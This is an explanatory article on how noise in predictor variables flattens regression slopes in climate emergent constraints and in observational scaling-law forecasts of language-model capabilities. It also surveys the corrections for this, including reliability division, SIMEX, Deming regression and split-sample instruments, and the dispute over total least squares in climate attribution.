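# Noisy predictors in emergent constraints and cross-model AI forecasts: how uncertain are the predictions?

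## Predicting an unmeasured quantity from a line fitted across models

An emergent constraint is a relationship, found across many climate models, between a quantity that scientists can measure today and one that they cannot. Scientists can combine it with a real measurement of the first quantity to narrow the plausible range of the second. Modelling groups around the world have built a few dozen climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and their results differ widely on some basic questions. The best-known case is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) gave a spread of 1.5 to 6 °C across the models of the time. Much of the spread arises because groups use different, defensible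 approximations for processes too small for a model's grid to resolve, including those in clouds.

AI forecasters use nearly the same method. They fit a relationship, called an observational scaling law, across existing language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and use it to predict one capability from scores on other benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

Both fields usually fit the line by ordinary least squares, which assumes that each model's predictor value is known exactly, though it rarely is. The fit also relies on few models, and the system being predicted may not come from the same population as those models.

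### The three steps

The procedure starts with an ensemble, the set of models across which someone fits the relationship. From each model the researcher takes two numbers: the predictor $x$, which has a measurable counterpart in the real world, and the response $y$, which does not yet have one. The second step is to fit a line through the resulting points, one point per model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

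Researchers then measure $x$ in the target system (the system the prediction is about), which here is the real climate. Putting the measured value into the line's equation gives the predicted $y$.

Hall, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Progressing emergent constraints on future climate change*, describe the approach as relying on strong statistical relationships across an ensemble. They explain that the label "emergent" is used because nobody can find the line from a single model, which supplies only one point.

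The earliest documented case is the snow-albedo feedback (albedo is reflectivity). Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more and the land warms further. Nobody can yet measure how strong this feedback will be over a century of warming, but a small version of it occurs every spring. In *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change*, Hall and Qu (2006) computed two quantities for each of 17 models: $x$, the fall in the reflectivity of northern land per degree of warming between April and May, and $y$, the fall in its April reflectivity per degree of warming between the twentieth century and the twenty-second. Models with a strong spring feedback also had a strong one under climate change, and the points lay close to a straight line. Hall and Qu attributed this to the snowpack adjusting so quickly to warmth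 that a spring thaw and a century of warming affect it in much the same way.

On their chart a dashed vertical line marks the spring feedback of the real world, estimated from satellite records and temperature data, with a grey bar around it for statistical error. Follow the dashed line up to the fitted line, go across to the vertical axis, and there is the prediction. (Hall and Qu themselves made a slightly different use of the chart. Most models missed the observed spring value, and they argued that correcting those errors would bring the projections closer together.)

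*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 31 models from CMIP6, an international collection of climate-model runs that succeeded CMIP5. Here $x$ is the warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, and $y$ is the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Across the 31 models, this response ranges from 1.33 to 2.79 K. Inserting the observed warming gives a prediction of 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K. The observation is therefore evidence against the most sensitive models, but it barely narrows the range at the lower end.

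### The same steps for language models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied the procedure to AI in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Their $x$ summarises a language model's scores on standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming. One of their choices for $y$ is the model's score on harder benchmarks that test it as an agent working through a task over many steps. They fitted the relationship on weaker models and used it to predict the agent scores of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models.

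Scores cannot exceed 100%, but a straight line fitted to raw scores would eventually predict scores above that limit. Ruan and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when the scores are suitably transformed. The three steps are otherwise the same. In practice, the target system is a new language model that already has standard benchmark scores but no agent score.

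Predictions are easier to check in AI than in climate science. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and committed to testing them on later models after four months. By 1 September they had 20 new models. Climate scientists can't do the same, because the climate has one trajectory and nobody can rerun it. Williamson and colleagues compare their position with that of hurricane forecasters, who solve almost identical atmospheric equations but see many storms, and so can drop approximations that predict badly. The nearest substitute in climate science is to check whether a line found in CMIP5 reappears in CMIP6. This tests whether the relationship holds among newer models, which often inherit code from the older ones, but not whether it holds in the real climate.

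### Statistical terms

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Covariance measures how much two quantities, $x$ and $y$, vary together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation $r$, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in $y$ that a straight-line fit on $x$ accounts for.

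Least squares picks the intercept and slope that make the sum of squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. With a hat to mark an estimate and a bar to mark a mean, the solution is

$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad \hat\beta_0 = \bar y - \hat\beta_1 \bar x$$

Only vertical distances enter. A point that sits too far left or right because someone mismeasured its $x$ gets no allowance for that.

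A confidence band around the line covers the plausible positions of the line, which gives the average $y$ at each $x$. A prediction interval is meant to contain one new value of $y$ with a stated probability, so it also has to allow for the scatter of individual points around the line. With thousands of independent models, the confidence band would shrink almost to nothing, while the prediction interval would stay about as wide as the scatter. The prediction interval is the relevant one for both the real climate and the next language model, because each is a single case.

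Coverage is how often intervals of a stated probability contain the true value. If 90% intervals contain it in only 60 cases out of 100, they are too narrow.

Bayesian methods use a probability distribution to describe what someone knows about an unknown quantity, such as the true slope. The prior is this distribution before the data are taken into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Using least squares also implies a choice of prior. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, point out that the usual least-squares analysis matches a Bayesian analysis with a prior that treats all slopes as equally plausible.

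### Notation

The symbol $x$ has so far covered several different things: what a model would show if one could run it forever, what it showed in the run that exists, and what an instrument recorded in the real world. Williamson and Sansom separate the true and the measured predictor of the target system, and they mark what belongs to the target with a star. Adding a symbol $w$ for the recorded predictor of each model does the same job for the ensemble. For models $i = 1, \dots, n$:

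$$w_i = x_i + u_i, \qquad y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + e_i$$

and for the target system:

$$z = x^* + v, \qquad y^* = \beta_0^* + \beta_1^* x^* + e^*$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Snow example | Language-model example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | true predictor of model $i$ | spring feedback averaged over an endless run | score over all questions of that kind |
| $w_i$ | recorded predictor of model $i$ | spring feedback in the run that exists | score on the actual benchmark |
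| $y_i$ | response of model $i$ | feedback under climate change | score as an agent |
| $x^*$, $y^*$ | true predictor and response of the target system | the real climate's two feedbacks | a new model's two capabilities |
| $z$ | measured predictor of the target system | satellite-based estimate | the new model's benchmark score |
| $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_z$ | standard deviations of the errors $u_i$ and $v$ | effect of limited run length; error of the satellite-based estimate | effect of a limited set of questions, in old models and new |
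| $\sigma$ | standard deviation of the scatter $e_i$ | distance of climate models from the line | distance of language models from the line |

A least-squares fit puts $w_i$ where $x_i$ should stand, because $w_i$ is all that anyone has.

### Five sources of uncertainty

The term $e_i$ is the scatter about the line. Two models can have the same predictor value and still differ in $y$, because the response also depends on other processes. Some scatter is expected in the climate case, where a relationship between two numbers summarizes a simulation with millions of variables.

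Observational error is the gap between $z$ and $x^*$. Hall and Qu's grey bar covers only the error from having a satellite record of about 20 years. It leaves out the error from converting the satellite measurements, which covered a single visible wavelength band, into an estimate for the whole spectrum. Hall and Qu warn that errors of this kind are nearly impossible to quantify and that the true range may be somewhat wider than the bar.

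If the line were known exactly and also held for the target, these two sources would combine simply. Assuming normal (bell-shaped) distributions, Williamson and colleagues give a formula which in the present notation centres $y^*$ on $\beta_0 + \beta_1 z$, with variance

$$\sigma^2 + \beta_1^2 \sigma_z^2$$

In an invented example, the fitted line has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 2, the measured predictor is 1.5, and the standard deviations are 0.3 for the scatter about the line and 0.2 for the observational error. The prediction is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. Its variance is 0.3² + (2 × 0.2)² = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and a 95% interval runs from about 3 to 5. The observational error contributes more to the variance than the larger scatter does because the slope doubles it.

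The fitted line is uncertain because another draw of models would have given a different slope and intercept, and this uncertainty grows as the ensemble shrinks. Williamson and colleagues put typical CMIP ensembles at around 10 to 40 models. The effective number is probably lower, since modelling centres share code and some submit several versions of one model. The correlation behind the line may also be due to chance. Williamson and colleagues illustrated this with toy ensembles in which every "model" was a random number generator with 100 outputs. In small ensembles, some of the 4,950 pairs of outputs correlated strongly by chance. Climate scientists therefore ask for a physical reason behind a constraint as well as a high correlation.

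Discrepancy is a systematic difference between the relationship in the ensemble and the one that holds for the target system, so $\beta_0^*$ and $\beta_1^*$ need not equal $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. Hall and colleagues warn that the method cannot reveal a bias that all the models share or an important process that they all lack. Until recently, for instance, many climate models left out the nitrogen cycle on land. Scarce nitrogen can limit the extra plant growth that carbon dioxide would otherwise cause, so a line fitted across such models might overstate how much carbon the land will absorb. In AI, a developer might train a model towards the benchmark questions, which would raise $x$ without the usual gain in $y$.

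Williamson and Sansom handle discrepancy by treating the real climate's coefficients as uncertain and centred on those of the ensemble, with an extra spread that the researcher must choose and justify. Standard practice sets that spread to zero, which in effect treats the real climate as one more model. They consider this indefensible, and it is hard to disagree, although the ensemble data cannot determine how large the spread should be.

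That leaves ensemble noise, the error $u_i$ in the predictors of the models used for the fit. Its main source in climate models is internal variability, the chaotic fluctuation that makes two runs of the same model differ. Boardman and colleagues average temperatures over 11 years to dampen it. A benchmark score has its own version of the problem, because a different set of equally hard questions would have produced a somewhat different score. How much this matters depends on how far apart the models truly are. Williamson and colleagues accordingly list it among the requirements for a useful constraint that the uncertainty in each model's $x$ be small next to the range across models. The reliability ratio puts a number on the same idea, as the share of the recorded variance that is true difference between models:

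$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \sigma_u^2}$$

A value of 1 means no noise, and a value of 0.5 means that half of the recorded variance is noise. Random error in $y$ tends to cancel as the ensemble grows, but random error in $x$ flattens the fitted slope, and adding more models with the same amount of noise does not correct this.

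## Theory: how error in the predictor flattens the line, and how to correct it

Ensemble noise flattens a least-squares line because it widens the spread of the recorded predictor without strengthening its link to the response. To see by how much, take an ensemble so large that sampling error disappears. Write $\sigma_x^2$ for the variance of the true predictor $x$ across models, and assume that the noise $u$ is independent of both $x$ and the scatter $e$. The noise then drops out of the covariance but stays in the variance:

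$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x+u,\ \beta_0+\beta_1 x+e) = \beta_1\sigma_x^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w) = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2$$

Least squares divides the covariance by the variance, so the fitted slope tends to

$$\hat\beta_1 \to \beta_1\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2} = \lambda\beta_1$$

This is regression dilution, or attenuation. Since the reliability ratio $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, the slope keeps its sign but shrinks toward zero. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2026) shows that noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the true spread reduces the slope by about 1%, noise one third as large as the true spread reduces it by about 10%, and noise as large as the true spread halves it. The formula does not depend on the number of models, so adding more of them does not reduce the bias.

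Error in the predictor also shifts the intercept. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, show that the intercept tends to $\beta_0+\beta_1(1-\lambda)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the predictor. The fitted line therefore pivots about the centre of the data. If the true slope is positive, the line is too high to the left of the centre and too low to the right.

### Why error in the response does not do the same

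Now suppose the error is in $y$ instead. An independent error has zero covariance with $w$, so the numerator of the slope stays the same, and the denominator does not contain $y$. The points scatter more, which makes the slope harder to estimate but does not bias it.

On a chart, error in $y$ pushes as many points up as down at any given horizontal position. Error in $x$ pushes points sideways, so the points at the far right are disproportionately ones that noise pushed to the right. Their responses belong to smaller true values of $x$, so they sit below the true line. At the far left, points sit above the line for the same reason.

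All of this needs the error in $x$ to be independent of the scatter in $y$. Without that assumption the slope tends to

$$\frac{\beta_1\sigma_x^2+\mathrm{Cov}(u,e)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

and a positive covariance can cancel the dilution or outweigh it. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, allow for such a link and find that least squares can then land well above the true slope. The risk is real for emergent constraints that take both quantities from the same climate-model run, because one chance warm decade could raise $x$ and $y$ together.

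Noise in $x$ also inflates the scatter around the fitted line. Subtracting the variance that the diluted line accounts for from the variance of $y$ leaves

$$\sigma^2+\beta_1^2\,\frac{\sigma_x^2\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

The second term is the variation in $y$ that the true predictor would explain but the recorded one cannot. A researcher who looks only at the residuals will attribute this variation to real differences between models.

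Fitting a more flexible curve does not prevent the flattening. Ting trained a small neural network, with over 4,000 adjustable parameters, on 1,000 points from the line $y=2x$ after adding noise to the inputs. At every noise level, its predictions shrank by the same factor as those of a straight-line fit. Penalising large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, did not reduce the shrinkage.

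### Regression to the mean

The same algebra explains why extreme measurements tend to precede less extreme ones. If $x$ and $u$ are normal, the average true predictor among models with recorded value $w$ is

$$E(x \mid w) = \mu+\lambda(w-\mu)$$

A model that scores far above average on a benchmark probably has a high true score and also had some luck with the questions. Its expected true score lies a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the way back from its recorded score towards the mean, and so does its expected score on a fresh set of equally hard questions. Moving each recorded score back by this fraction and then applying the true relationship, whose slope is $\beta_1$, gives the least-squares line, with its diluted slope $\lambda\beta_1$.

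People have long misread this effect. Fontanari and Santos recount that Francis Galton, who noticed in 1886 that tall fathers had less tall sons, at first thought a biological mechanism was keeping the population stable. He dropped causal explanations once he saw that tall sons also had less tall fathers. In 1933 Horace Secrist similarly mistook companies' temporary ups and downs for a law that firms converge on mediocrity, and the statistician Harold Hotelling refuted his argument.

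### A worked example

Let the true slope be 2 and the intercept 0. The true predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 0.5, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5. The reliability ratio is then 1/1.5, or two thirds. The fitted slope is 1.33 and not 2, and the residual variance is 0.25 + 4 × 0.5/1.5 = 1.58, which gives a standard deviation of 1.26. A nominal 90% prediction interval reaches 1.645 × 1.26 = 2.07 either side of the fitted line. (The ensemble is still very large here, so the line itself has no sampling error.)

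Suppose that the target systems have exact measurements, $z=x^*$. The table gives the share of them that the interval contains.

| True predictor of the target | Average true response | Fitted line | Nominal 90% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0 | 0 | −2.07 to 2.07 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | −0.74 to 3.40 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.60 to 4.74 | 93% |
| 3 | 6 | 4.00 | 1.93 to 6.07 | 56% |
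| 4 | 8 | 5.33 | 3.26 to 7.40 | 12% |

At the mean, the line is correct, but the interval is about two and a half times as wide as necessary because it includes ensemble noise as if it were scatter in $y$. Above the mean, the line underpredicts by two thirds of a unit for each unit of $x^*$. At three units, the interval's upper edge barely reaches the average response, and the errors are all on one side.

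Average coverage hides this problem. The interval contains the truth for 99% of targets drawn at random from the same population, so a check that pools all targets would make it look merely cautious. The failures fall on extreme targets, which are often the ones people want to forecast.

### When a flattened line still predicts well

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) argue in *Causal Dantzig* that a forecaster who will have only the noisy predictor can ignore attenuation, because the smaller coefficient by definition gives the best linear prediction of the response from that predictor. They add that attenuation matters for anyone asking how an intervention on the true $x$ would change $y$, since the diluted slope understates that effect.

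Ting warns that models trained on noisy inputs predict high values too low and low values too high. This is consistent with the claim above, because the two claims group the targets differently. In the example, suppose the targets are measured with the same noise as the ensemble. Targets with a *recorded* value of 3 have true predictors that average 2 and responses that average 4, and the fitted line correctly predicts 4. Targets with a *true* value of 3 have responses that average 6, but their predictions average only 4. A forecaster sees only the recorded value and so can claim only the first kind of accuracy, but the 90% interval does cover the response 90% of the time at every recorded value.

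Correcting the slope would make these predictions worse. Putting the noisy $z$ into the true line gives an error variance of $\sigma^2+\beta_1^2\sigma_z^2$, the formula from the previous section. Here that is 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.25, compared with 1.58 for the diluted line. The formula uses $z$ as the estimate of the true predictor, whereas the least-squares fit already accounts for regression to the mean.

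For the argument to work, though, the target has to come from the same population as the ensemble and carry the same amount of noise. If targets come from a population with mean $\mu^*$ and variance $\sigma_{x^*}^2$, and their measurements have error variance $\sigma_z^2$, the best prediction (assuming that the relationship itself still holds) is

$$E(y^* \mid z) = \beta_0+\beta_1\left[\mu^*+\lambda^*(z-\mu^*)\right], \qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\sigma_{x^*}^2}{\sigma_{x^*}^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

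The least-squares line uses the ensemble's $\mu$ and $\lambda$ instead of the target's. Changing one condition at a time in the example shows how this affects the prediction error. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared error, and the last column is for predictions made by putting $z$ directly into the true line.

| Targets | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval | Typical error, diluted line | Typical error, true line |
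|---|---|---|---|
| Same population, same noise | 90% | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Same population, no noise | 99% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Same population, twice the noise variance | 81% | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Population mean 2 units higher, same noise | 72% | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| Population mean 3 units higher, same noise | 52% | 2.36 | 1.50 |

New language models tend to resemble the bottom two rows. Old and new models answer the same benchmark questions, so the noise may be similar, but developers mostly release models that score above earlier ones. Ruan and colleagues deliberately fitted a range that excluded GPT-4. Dilution lowers forecasts for such models by $\beta_1(1-\lambda)(\mu^*-\mu)$, an amount that depends heavily on the predictor's reliability. Raising the reliability from 0.67 to 0.95 would cut the average error in the last row from 2 units to 0.3, which is less than the scatter.

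With climate models, the more obvious difference is in the noise. A modelling group can average several runs of its model but not of the real climate, so the observation may well be noisier than the ensemble's predictors. But Li and Li (2026), in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, cite work that finds more internal variability in simulations than in observations at several regional scales. Which effect is larger will vary between constraints, and a researcher has to estimate both noise variances to find out.

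Even a modest flattening of the slope can change the conclusion when a line is extrapolated. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013), in *Life After Earth*, re-examined a regression of the logarithm of functional genome size on the date at which major groups of organisms arose. Extended backwards, the original line reached zero about 9.5 billion years ago, and its proponents concluded that life is older than the Earth. But the dates are uncertain, so the line is too flat and reaches zero too early. For dating errors of about half a billion years, Marzban and colleagues estimated that the slope should be multiplied by 1.14. The resulting 95% interval included 4.5 billion years, roughly the age of the Earth.

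Correcting the line has a much smaller effect on its own. Their figures imply that the corrected line reaches zero at about 8.5 billion years, and they needed a factor of 2.7 to bring it to 4.5 billion. The rest of the effect comes from the width of the interval. Their printed formula for that width appears to use the variance of the true dates where it should use the variance of the dating errors, which would make the interval too wide. The direction of the correction is well established, but whether it makes these data consistent with a young origin of life is less certain.

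### Dividing by the reliability ratio

The obvious correction is to divide the fitted slope by an estimate of $\lambda$. In the example, dividing 1.33 by two thirds gives a corrected slope of 2. The method requires no information about noise in $y$, and Fontanari and Santos point out that it works equally well for negative slopes.

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested this correction on synthetic data about users of a language model. In the data, the quality each user experienced had an effect of exactly 1.0 on how often they used the product. Experienced quality was a noisy predictor because each user's mix of tasks, such as coding and creative writing, had to be estimated from a few weeks of activity. The estimates recovered 78.5% of the effect with three weeks of activity, 84.9% with five and 86.7% with seven, as one would expect if longer records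 carry less noise. The main analysis gave an estimate of 0.876, which became 1.017 when divided by an estimated reliability of 0.861.

That reliability came from the correlation between each user's task mix before and after new versions of the model. If users had really changed their habits in between, the correlation would have fallen, the calculation would have counted the change as noise, and the corrected slope would have been too steep. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $\lambda$. In the worked example, someone who estimated the reliability at 0.5 would report a slope of 2.67, which is as far above the true slope as the uncorrected slope is below it.

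A researcher cannot reuse a reliability $\lambda$ estimated on a different set of models, because $\lambda$ depends on how much the models differ from one another as well as on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 if the models' true values have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.33 on the same test if the standard deviation is 0.5. A benchmark that separates a mixed set of language models well may therefore be a poor predictor among the strongest few.

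The division is exact only for straight lines. Tribbia's model was a curve, so the correction was approximate, and Tribbia warns that it may overshoot for more strongly curved outcomes. The same problem applies to the S-shaped curves in AI forecasting, unless the transformation that straightens them also leaves the noise with roughly constant variance.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) suits curved relationships better. Since researchers can't remove the noise already in the data, they add artificial noise of known variance to the recorded predictors and refit the curve. They repeat this many times, average the coefficients, and then do the same with larger amounts of added noise. Plotting the average coefficient against the total noise and extending the plot back to zero noise gives the corrected estimate.

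In the worked example, the slope is 1.33 with the original noise. Adding noise of the same variance lowers it to 1.00, and adding twice that variance lowers it to 0.80. A straight line through the first two values, extended back to zero noise, gives 1.67, which removes half of the bias. A quadratic through all three gives 1.80, which removes about 70%. Only the correct curve, here a constant divided by the total variance of $w$, gives the true slope of 2. The result therefore depends on the choice of curve, which can't be tested with the data because there are no observations with less than the original noise. Like division by $\lambda$, the method also requires knowing $\sigma_u^2$ in advance.

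### Reverse regression as a bound

Without any estimate of the noise, one can still say something about the slope. Swap the axes, regress $w$ on $y$, and turn the result back into a slope of $y$ on $x$. In a large ensemble this gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(w,y)} = \beta_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta_1\sigma_x^2}$$

which is too steep, because the swapped regression treats all the scatter as error in $x$. Ordinary least squares treats all of it as error in $y$ and is too flat. The true slope lies between the two, provided that the errors are independent of each other and of $x$. In the example the bounds are 1.33 and 2.13.

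The ratio of the lower bound to the upper one is $r^2$, the squared correlation, so the scatterplot shows roughly how close together, and therefore how useful, the bounds will be. Here $r^2$ is 0.63. With a correlation of 0.6, $r^2$ is 0.36 and the upper bound is nearly three times the lower. In a small ensemble, both bounds also have sampling error. They are best used as a check on other corrections, because an estimate clearly outside them relies on an assumption that the data contradict.

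### Deming regression and total least squares

To pick one slope between the bounds, a researcher has to say how much of the error belongs to each axis. Deming regression does this through the ratio $\delta$ of the error variance in $y$ to the error variance in $x$. Writing $V_y$, $V_w$ and $C$ for the two variances and the covariance, Fontanari and Santos give the slope as

$$\hat\beta_\delta=\frac{V_y-\delta V_w+\sqrt{(V_y-\delta V_w)^2+4\delta C^2}}{2C}$$

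As $\delta$ grows without limit, this becomes ordinary least squares, and at zero it becomes the reverse regression. Setting $\delta=1$ gives orthogonal regression, which minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. Total least squares extends it to several predictors. In the example, $V_y$ is 4.25, $V_w$ is 1.5 and $C$ is 2. The correct $\delta$ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which gives a slope of exactly 2, while $\delta=1$ gives 1.90.

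Orthogonal regression does well in that example only because there is so little scatter. If the standard deviation of the scatter rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, ordinary least squares still tends to 1.33. Orthogonal regression now gives 2.74, which overestimates the slope by more than ordinary least squares underestimates it.

The "error in $y$" has to include the scatter $e$, the real differences between models that the predictor does not capture, as well as any error in measuring $y$. Entering only measurement errors makes $\delta$ too small and the slope too steep. Ting's correction for neural networks estimates the true inputs together with the network's weights, and reduces to Deming regression for a straight line. It leaves out the scatter for simplicity, which may be harmless for some problems in astronomy, Ting's field. Across climate models or language models, the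 scatter is often the largest part of the error.

Fontanari and Santos say that choosing the ratio usually amounts to an educated guess or a convention. With the convention $\delta=1$, the result also depends on units, so recording $y$ in tenths of a degree instead of degrees gives a different line even after converting back to degrees. Another convention, popular in ecology, is the reduced major axis, which divides the standard deviation of $y$ by that of $w$. It gives a slope of 1.68 in the original example, and it would be too steep in any data set with scatter in $y$ and no noise in $x$. All of these formulas except least squares also become erratic when there is little or no relationship to find. The Deming slope has the covariance in its denominator, so it can take almost any value when the covariance is near zero.

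### Instrumental variables from split samples

A second measurement of each model can replace the assumption about variances. Suppose that $w_a$ and $w_b$ both measure $x$ with independent errors. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_b,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(w_b,w_a)}=\frac{\beta_1\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}=\beta_1$$

The noise in $w_b$ is unrelated to both $y$ and the noise in $w_a$, so it drops out of the numerator and the denominator. Economists call $w_b$ an instrumental variable for $w_a$.

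Canen and Enamorado obtain the second measurement by splitting the data they already have. They are concerned with political scientists who score texts with a language model or another algorithm and then put the scores into a regression as if they were exact. In their simulations, least squares sometimes recovered only about half of the true coefficient, while the split-sample estimates were often within 0.01 of it. They also reanalyzed a study of over half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches on topics more typical of women drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the estimated effect grew by 50 to 100%. Removing dilution would be expected to increase the estimate, but the true effect for real speeches is unknown, so the new estimates can't be checked against it.

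The method is easy to apply to benchmarks and climate models. One can split a benchmark's questions randomly into halves, or use two runs of the same climate model from different starting conditions. In the worked example, each half of the benchmark would have a noise variance of 1, compared with 0.5 for the full benchmark. Regressing on one half alone would give a slope of 1, and using the other half as the instrument would restore the slope to 2.

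The method works less well when both halves share errors, and Canen and Enamorado name such correlated errors as their main limitation. If a language model saw leaked benchmark questions during training, both halves of its score go up and the method counts the increase as real ability. Separate runs of a climate model share fewer errors, because chaos makes their fluctuations diverge, but a bias in how the model represents clouds affects both runs. The estimate is also less precise than one that uses a set of exact measurements, where these exist, and it becomes unstable when the two halves are only weakly correlated.

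Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a related method that needs no repeated measurements. It compares two groups with equal noise but different true spreads. Subtracting one group's variance from the other's removes the noise variance, so with a single predictor the slope is the difference in covariances divided by the difference in variances. If the first group is the ensemble of the worked example and the second has the same noise but a true variance of only 0.25, the covariances are 2 and 0.5, the observed variances are 1.5 and 0.75, and the slope is 1.5/0.75 = 2. Two generations of climate models might serve as the groups, if the assumption of equal noise were defensible and their spreads differed enough to keep the denominator away from zero.

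### The dispute over total least squares in climate attribution

Climate scientists have long used one of these corrections, and they disagree about it. They use it in attribution, the study of how much of the observed warming comes from each possible cause. *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix* (Li and Li, 2025) describes the standard method, optimal fingerprinting. Researchers regress observed temperatures on the patterns that climate models simulate in response to causes such as greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanic eruptions. The data points are places and periods rather than models. If the confidence interval for a coefficient, called a scaling factor, lies above zero, researchers say that they have detected the cause. If the interval also contains 1, the simulated response agrees with the observed one.

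The simulated patterns are averages over a limited number of runs, so internal variability contaminates them and least squares would pull the scaling factors towards zero. Since 2003 the usual remedy has been total least squares. For a single pattern, averaged over $n$ runs, and after rescaling to make the errors equal in size and independent, it chooses the $\beta$ that minimises

$$\frac{\sum_j (y_j-\beta w_j)^2}{1+\beta^2/n}$$

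This is Deming regression with $\delta=n$. There is no need to guess the ratio of the variances, because averaging over $n$ runs divides the noise variance by $n$. The method assumes that the models have the same internal variability as the real climate and that nothing else adds error to $y$.

The economist Ross McKitrick criticised the framework in stages. In 2021 he objected to an older step, the use of simulated variability to weight the observations, and argued that the original paper had misstated the theorem it relied on. Chen, Chen and Mu (2022), in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies*, replied that much of this criticism fails if two conditions hold. The simulations that supply the weights must be independent of the observations, and they must reproduce the real climate's variability. They thought the first condition was easy to defend and the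 second harder. They showed that if the second fails, the estimates remain unbiased but no longer have the smallest possible variance.

Their reply treats the simulated patterns as exact, so it does not address McKitrick's later objection to total least squares. McKitrick (2024), in *Total least squares bias in climate fingerprinting regressions*, points out that proofs that the method is consistent with several predictors require equal noise variances across the variables. In a preprint, *Total Least Squares Bias when Explanatory Variables are Correlated*, McKitrick used simulations to argue that when the variances differ, total least squares is generally more biased than ordinary least squares. The single-predictor example above shows how this can happen. The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters for real attribution results depends on how unequal the variances are.

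Statisticians who work on fingerprinting have since conceded part of the point. In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report tests that rejected equal variability in many regions. They also explain that the usual intervals cover the true value less often than they should, because they ignore the uncertainty in the pattern of variability, which has to be estimated from a small number of simulations. Their analysis had 181 simulations to estimate how variability is related across as many as 962 data points in a single region.

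Li and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a method that lets simulated and real variability differ in size. Human influence still accounted for 1.01 to 1.25 °C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2020, compared with an observed 1.21 °C. In the analysis that separated human from natural causes, total least squares gave similar central estimates on the same data, but its intervals were narrow enough to suggest a detectable effect of natural causes. The newer method's wider intervals did not support such an effect. Li and colleagues concede that one data set cannot show which intervals are right, and they prefer the newer method on the basis of earlier simulation studies.

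The equal-noise assumption is doubtful, as McKitrick said, but the finding of human-caused warming does not depend on it. The newer methods still assume that simulated variability has the right spatial pattern and differs from real variability only in scale. Li and Li (2026) make the same assumption, with separate scale factors for the observations, the simulated patterns and the simulations that supply the weights, and reach different conclusions from existing methods in several regions.

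### Why a corrected slope is less certain

Correcting the slope for dilution also increases its standard error. If $\lambda$ is known, dividing by it multiplies both the slope and its standard error by $1/\lambda$. Their ratio, which determines whether the relationship is distinguishable from zero, stays the same, so the correction cannot turn a weak constraint into a strong one.

In Tribbia's result, the correction stretched the 95% interval from 0.788–0.955, which excluded the true value of 1.0, to 0.915–1.109, which includes it. Tribbia describes the second interval as also allowing for uncertainty in the reliability, but its ends equal the old ends divided by 0.861, to three decimal places. Either that uncertainty was negligible or the calculation left it out.

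In small ensembles it is far from negligible. Marzban and colleagues give a formula that they take from earlier work by Frost and Thompson. In the notation used here, with $V$ for the variance of the uncorrected slope, the variance of the corrected one is approximately

$$\frac{V}{\lambda^2}+\frac{\hat\beta_1^2+V}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda^2}-1\right)^2$$

The first term is the stretching, and the second comes from having to estimate the reliability $\lambda$, here from two measurements of each of the $n$ models. In the worked example with 30 models, the uncorrected slope of 1.33 has a standard error of about 0.19. Dividing by a known reliability raises the standard error to 0.28, and estimating the reliability from the same 30 models raises it to 0.42. The corrected slope of 2 is then less than five standard errors from zero, whereas the uncorrected slope was about seven.

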